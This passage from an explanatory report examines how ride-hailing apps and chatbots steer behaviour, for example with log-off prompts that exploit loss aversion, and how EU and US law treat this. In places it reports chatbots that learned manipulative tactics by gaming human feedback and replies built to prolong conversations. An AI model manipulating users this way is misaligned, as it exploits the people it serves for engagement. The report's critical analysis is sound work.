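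The result is strong for a single conversation, but the interface relied on labels it would lack in real use. They came from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic before each reply was written. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their software hardly agreed with human judges, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. A company could log its chatbot's instructions, but a chatbot that has learned to manipulate through training may not produce a plan.

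The experiment also had no honest chatbot and no group that saw only a general warning, so we can't tell whether people rejected just the manipulative parts of the advice or stopped believing anything the chatbot wrote. A warning that makes people distrust good advice too does some harm. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

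Someone who learns that a chatbot has a hidden agenda has reason to doubt its claims, but a log-off prompt showing a driver that he is $10 short of earning $330 is true even if he knows why the app shows it. The prompt may keep working if falling short still feels like a loss. Explaining the likely pay and the tiring hour ahead might help more than explaining loss aversion, and a trial could easily compare the two.

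General explanations are even further removed from the moment when someone makes a decision. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) quotes a Meituan researcher who said the company had held 11 rounds of disclosure on how it assigns orders, sets prices and decides rewards and penalties. Xinhua gives no data on whether couriers understood their pay better or worked differently as a result.

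### Using the same methods to help

A platform that can detect when a driver is about to stop can also detect when the driver should rest. Grab, a ride-hailing company in South-East Asia, prompts car drivers to take a five-hour break after 10 hours online and motorcyclists to take a six-hour break after 11 (Grab, 2023). Drivers often overlooked its early reminders, so the company added pictures and a prominent green button for going offline, whereas Uber had highlighted the option to "Keep driving".

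Grab reports that in test groups in Vietnam and Indonesia significantly fewer drivers exceeded the recommended hours, with little or no effect on the supply of rides. It gives no figures, and a company has every reason to publicise a success. If the claim about supply is right, the platform gained little from the last hours of very long shifts and loses little by protecting drivers from them. Schubert and Wang's results suggest that breaks could even make up for the working time they take, though an attention test lasting about an hour is a poor substitute for a night's driving.

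Other trials have used defaults and targets to help people save. Bernal Lobato (2019) registered a trial in Peru, *The impact of digital saving account on savings and welfare*, with 5,022 drivers for the ride-hailing company Cabify. One group could have 2 per cent of their weekly earnings saved automatically. Another could save 3 per cent, but only in weeks when earnings passed a threshold that each driver chose. Drivers could leave either plan at any time without penalty. A third group received no offer.

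The threshold plan uses a reference point in the driver's favour, because it takes money only in good weeks, when saving is less likely to feel like a loss. The Inter-American Development Bank reported that 18 per cent of drivers joined in the first month. This shows demand for the plans, but not that drivers ended up with more money, since they could have saved less elsewhere or borrowed more.

ideas42's *Making Saving for a More Secure Future Salient* describes a programme in Chile for agents who handle banking transactions for a commission. After three months, agents invited to save automatically had balances 25 per cent higher on average than those not invited, a difference of $29. Agents who enrolled had 2.4 times as much as the control group, but people who enrol are probably keener savers to begin with, so the 25 per cent figure is a better guide to the programme's effect.

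Wording alone can get people to sign up for a plan without keeping them enrolled. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which four times as many people signed up to save when the offer was $5 a day as when it was a monthly sum. Leaving was easy and many did, and after three months only one in five of those offered the daily plan were still enrolled. The daily framing may have helped people start something they wanted to do, or led some to accept a plan they couldn't afford.

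None of these trials tested a message that helps drivers choose better hours. The driver in the worked example would earn $12 more for the same 18 hours by moving two of them from the day that pays $24 an hour to the day that pays $30. A platform could suggest going home early on the slow day and staying out later on the busy one, which would put more cars on the road when passengers need them. It could test this suggestion with the same software that tests log-off prompts, using drivers' hourly earnings as the reward.

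## What the law forbids and requires

A platform that profits from log-off prompts has little reason to replace them with advice to go home early, unless the law gives it one. The laws that come closest to doing so cover manipulation by AI, automated management of workers and use of personal data.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 5 has banned certain practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. It applies only if four conditions hold together:

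1. a company supplies or uses an AI system;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
4. the resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how regulators should interpret these conditions, although the courts make the final decision.

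The "$10 short" prompt probably meets the first condition if a bandit algorithm chose it. It probably doesn't if someone programmed the app to show it to every driver, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A manager who wrote "Make it to $330" to exploit loss aversion could therefore escape a ban that would apply if an algorithm had found the same message by trial and error.

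The prompt isn't subliminal, since drivers can read it, and it isn't false. It is harder to decide whether it is "purposefully manipulative". Despite that wording, the European Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned it by gaming human feedback, as the chatbot trained on simulated users did. The technique doesn't have to be hidden either, because the ban also protects people who notice the influence but can't resist it.

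The law still permits persuasion that is open about the system's aims and gives people accurate, relevant information. A message estimating what a worker will earn in the next hour would qualify. A message saying how far the worker's earnings are from a round number is also accurate, but that distance has little to do with whether the next hour is worth working.

The third condition depends on how many drivers the prompt affects and how strongly. In the invented example, a platform could point out that 85 drivers in 100 still went home. Regulators normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but if the manipulation is personalised, they can examine its effect on particular people. Targeting the most responsive drivers could therefore make a prompt easier to challenge.

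The prompt is most likely to fail the fourth condition, because losing $4 on one evening is not significant harm. Recital 29 of the Act includes harms that accumulate over time, and a driver who gives in on 250 nights a year loses $1,000. But the guidelines require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A platform that costs 250,000 drivers $4 each would therefore be at less legal risk than one that costs 1,000 drivers $1,000 each, although drivers lose $1 million in both cases.

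Driver fatigue might be a better basis for a case than financial harm. The Act counts physical harm, including harm to other people, so a crash that injured a passenger would qualify. But a regulator would have to show that the prompt made such crashes reasonably likely, and no published trial has measured whether log-off prompts cause them.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

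The same conditions apply to chatbots. The "one more thing" reply held people for an extra 82 seconds on average, which is too little to count as significant harm. But the guidelines do give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. EU consumer law also protects chatbot users by restricting misleading and aggressive practices, whether or not they cause significant harm. It generally doesn't protect drivers, because they use the app for work.

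### A closed list of vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator must show that the system distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, but doesn't have to prove that it uses a manipulative technique or impairs people's ability to decide. The table applies the guidelines to people a learning system might single out.

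| People the system targets | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover their vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| Drivers living in extreme poverty | Yes |
| Drivers with too much debt | Possibly |
| Migrants without secure status | Possibly |
| Older people with reduced cognitive capacity | Yes |
| Lonely chatbot users | No |
| New drivers | No, inexperience is not on the list |
| Drivers with strong loss aversion | No, unless it results from something on the list |

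The invented bandit algorithm exploited loss aversion and inexperience, so this ban would not cover its main targets. The ban might apply if the algorithm mostly ended up targeting drivers in debt. The European Commission says that targeting people by a characteristic closely related to income, such as living in a poor postcode, can fall under the ban, but targeting them by a loosely related one, such as the model of their phone, does not.

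An algorithm doesn't automatically break the ban if it unintentionally affects poor people more than others. But a company can break the ban if it does nothing when it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to cause significant harm. This could discourage a company from checking whether its prompts work mainly on drivers who are behind on the rent.

### Rules for managing workers by algorithm

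The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms such as Uber. Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems monitor and decide, and how workers' data or behaviour affects those decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a human to review it. Only a human may suspend or close an account.

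These rights help a suspended driver more than one who worked late after seeing a "$10 short" message at log-off. The second driver doesn't know that the app could have shown a different message, so has no obvious decision to question. The duty to explain how the system works could be more useful here. If a platform had to disclose that it chooses log-off messages by the commission they are expected to add, drivers' representatives would know what to challenge.

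Article 7 also forbids platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. A platform that recorded which drivers seemed anxious would break this rule, but a bandit algorithm needs only data on earnings, hours and past responses. Drivers could argue that a score for how readily someone gives in to prompts describes their psychological state, but the directive doesn't settle whether it does. The AI Act separately bans detecting emotions at work, and Recital 44 cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers as the reason. That ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it wouldn't apply to a bandit algorithm that uses none.

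The rule that comes closest to covering the log-off prompt is about safety. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, platforms may not use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health. Unlike the AI Act, this rule doesn't require significant harm. A prompt after 11 hours of driving could plausibly count as undue pressure, though one after three hours probably wouldn't.

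But "platform workers" here means people with an employment relationship, so self-employed drivers don't get this protection, though they do get the directive's protections on data and human review. They may be reclassified as employees, because the directive presumes employment if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days later, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on employment status for platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

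The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies, so a driver in Berlin can't rely on it directly against Uber until Germany passes a law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws in their late legislation.

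The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them. These systems include AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, monitors their performance or makes decisions affecting the terms of their work. Developers will have to manage the risks and design for human oversight, and employers will have to tell workers that they use such a system. Software that ignores who the driver is, as DiDi's subsidy system does, may fall outside the part on allocating tasks. It is also unclear whether choosing a log-off message affects the terms of someone's work.

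### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies throughout the EU, and the UK has kept a similar law. The Oxford audit relied on the right of access to personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions in some cases, for example when a contract requires them, but people can then ask for a human to intervene.

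Drivers used these rights against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In 2023 the court found that Uber had removed several drivers through automated decisions in which humans played little more than a symbolic role. It ordered Ola to explain the automated processing behind drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. A platform would need a record like an earnings profile to target prompts or pay, so this part of the ruling could help drivers find out whether they are being targeted.

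The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

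Losing an account clearly has a significant effect on a driver, because it cuts off their income from the app. Pay set separately for each trip is a harder case, which the collective action in Amsterdam may test. A log-off message is harder still, because the driver makes the final decision. A driver might have more success with the GDPR's right to object to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. If a platform justifies its targeting by its own "legitimate interests", it must stop the profiling when a driver objects, unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Drivers could use this right to opt out of personalised prompts, but not prompts that everyone sees.

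### The United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act or the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. It said in 2022 that it would use these powers to protect gig workers, however companies classify them.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. A $4 loss repeated across 250,000 log-offs could therefore be substantial, whereas under the AI Act it would matter how the loss was spread among drivers. But the FTC would struggle to show that drivers couldn't avoid the loss, because the screen has a "Go offline" button. Passengers' shorter waits would also count in the platform's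 favour, but its extra commission would not.

The FTC's cases against Lyft and Amazon involved clearer wrongs than an accurate message that works through a bias. Lyft agreed in 2024 to pay $2.1 million over claims that exaggerated what drivers earned. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over FTC allegations that its designs signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

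States have tried to regulate pay based on personal data. A Colorado bill in 2025 would have banned companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but it did not become law. New York passed a law that year requiring companies to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data. The law doesn't cover wages, so it doesn't require a company to tell a driver why a colleague received a better offer. California's governor vetoed a 2025 bill that would have limited the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

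Companion chatbots face more specific rules. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that the companion isn't human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and reminders to take breaks for users the company knows are minors.

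An earlier version of the California bill would also have required companies to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law deals with some of the worst things that can happen in a long conversation but leaves companies free to reward a chatbot for making conversations longer.

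### How much regulation would cost

Platforms argue that stricter rules would make work less flexible and service worse. Restricting log-off prompts alone would have little effect on service. In the earlier example, prompts to 50,000 drivers added 700 hours a night. If those drivers work eight hours each, that is less than 0.2 per cent of their total hours.

A broad rule could do more damage by hurting the drivers it is meant to protect. If regulators treated every message that lengthens shifts as suspect, platforms might stop telling drivers about concerts or, as Lyft does, showing them what passengers paid.

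Proving a violation is a more serious difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. The Uber fine came four years after the last of the events it covered, even though drivers knew at once that their accounts had stopped working. Drivers who stay logged in because of a log-off prompt may not know that it influenced them.

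The EU's ban doesn't require intent, so a regulator doesn't have to work out what strategy an algorithm has learned. Evidence of the algorithm's effects is enough, and harm only has to be reasonably likely. But the best evidence would come from a randomised trial inside the app. A law could require large platforms to run such trials and keep the results, and exempt small companies from the expense.

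### Whether pay and employment rules are simpler

Some reformers would rather change what platforms gain from extra drivers. In the hypothetical town from earlier, extra drivers added nothing to the platform's pay bill. If the platform had to pay every driver at least £18 for each hour online, raising the number from 100 to 120 would cost it £360 an hour. It would then encourage the extra drivers to stay only if shorter waits were worth that much to it. Nobody would have to prove a bias, a manipulative technique or harm to enforce the rule.

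But a pay floor has no effect in busy hours. On the $30 day, the driver who works a ninth hour to reach a higher target already earns more than an $18 minimum, so the platform would still gain at the driver's expense. Minimum pay would remove the platform's incentive to keep too many drivers waiting, but not its incentive to keep tired drivers working when demand is high.

Employee status could help with those hours, because it brings limits on working time and the directive's protection from undue pressure. It would also give platforms more reason to set fixed shifts, which some drivers would dislike. The lockouts that followed New York's minimum-pay rule suggest that drivers could lose some freedom to choose when they work.

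Companies may also resist the change, so even a simple rule can take years to enforce. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and a law followed a year later. Some companies changed their practices, but Glovo kept hiring self-employed riders, as EUobserver reports. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers* describes a company that made changes "clearly designed to evade compliance with the law", and faced no enforced penalty in the law's first year. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

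Pay rules would not help people who stay online without being paid, either. A chatbot company owes its users no wage, so a longer conversation costs it only the extra computing. To protect those users, the law would have to regulate the chatbot's behaviour or what its developers reward.
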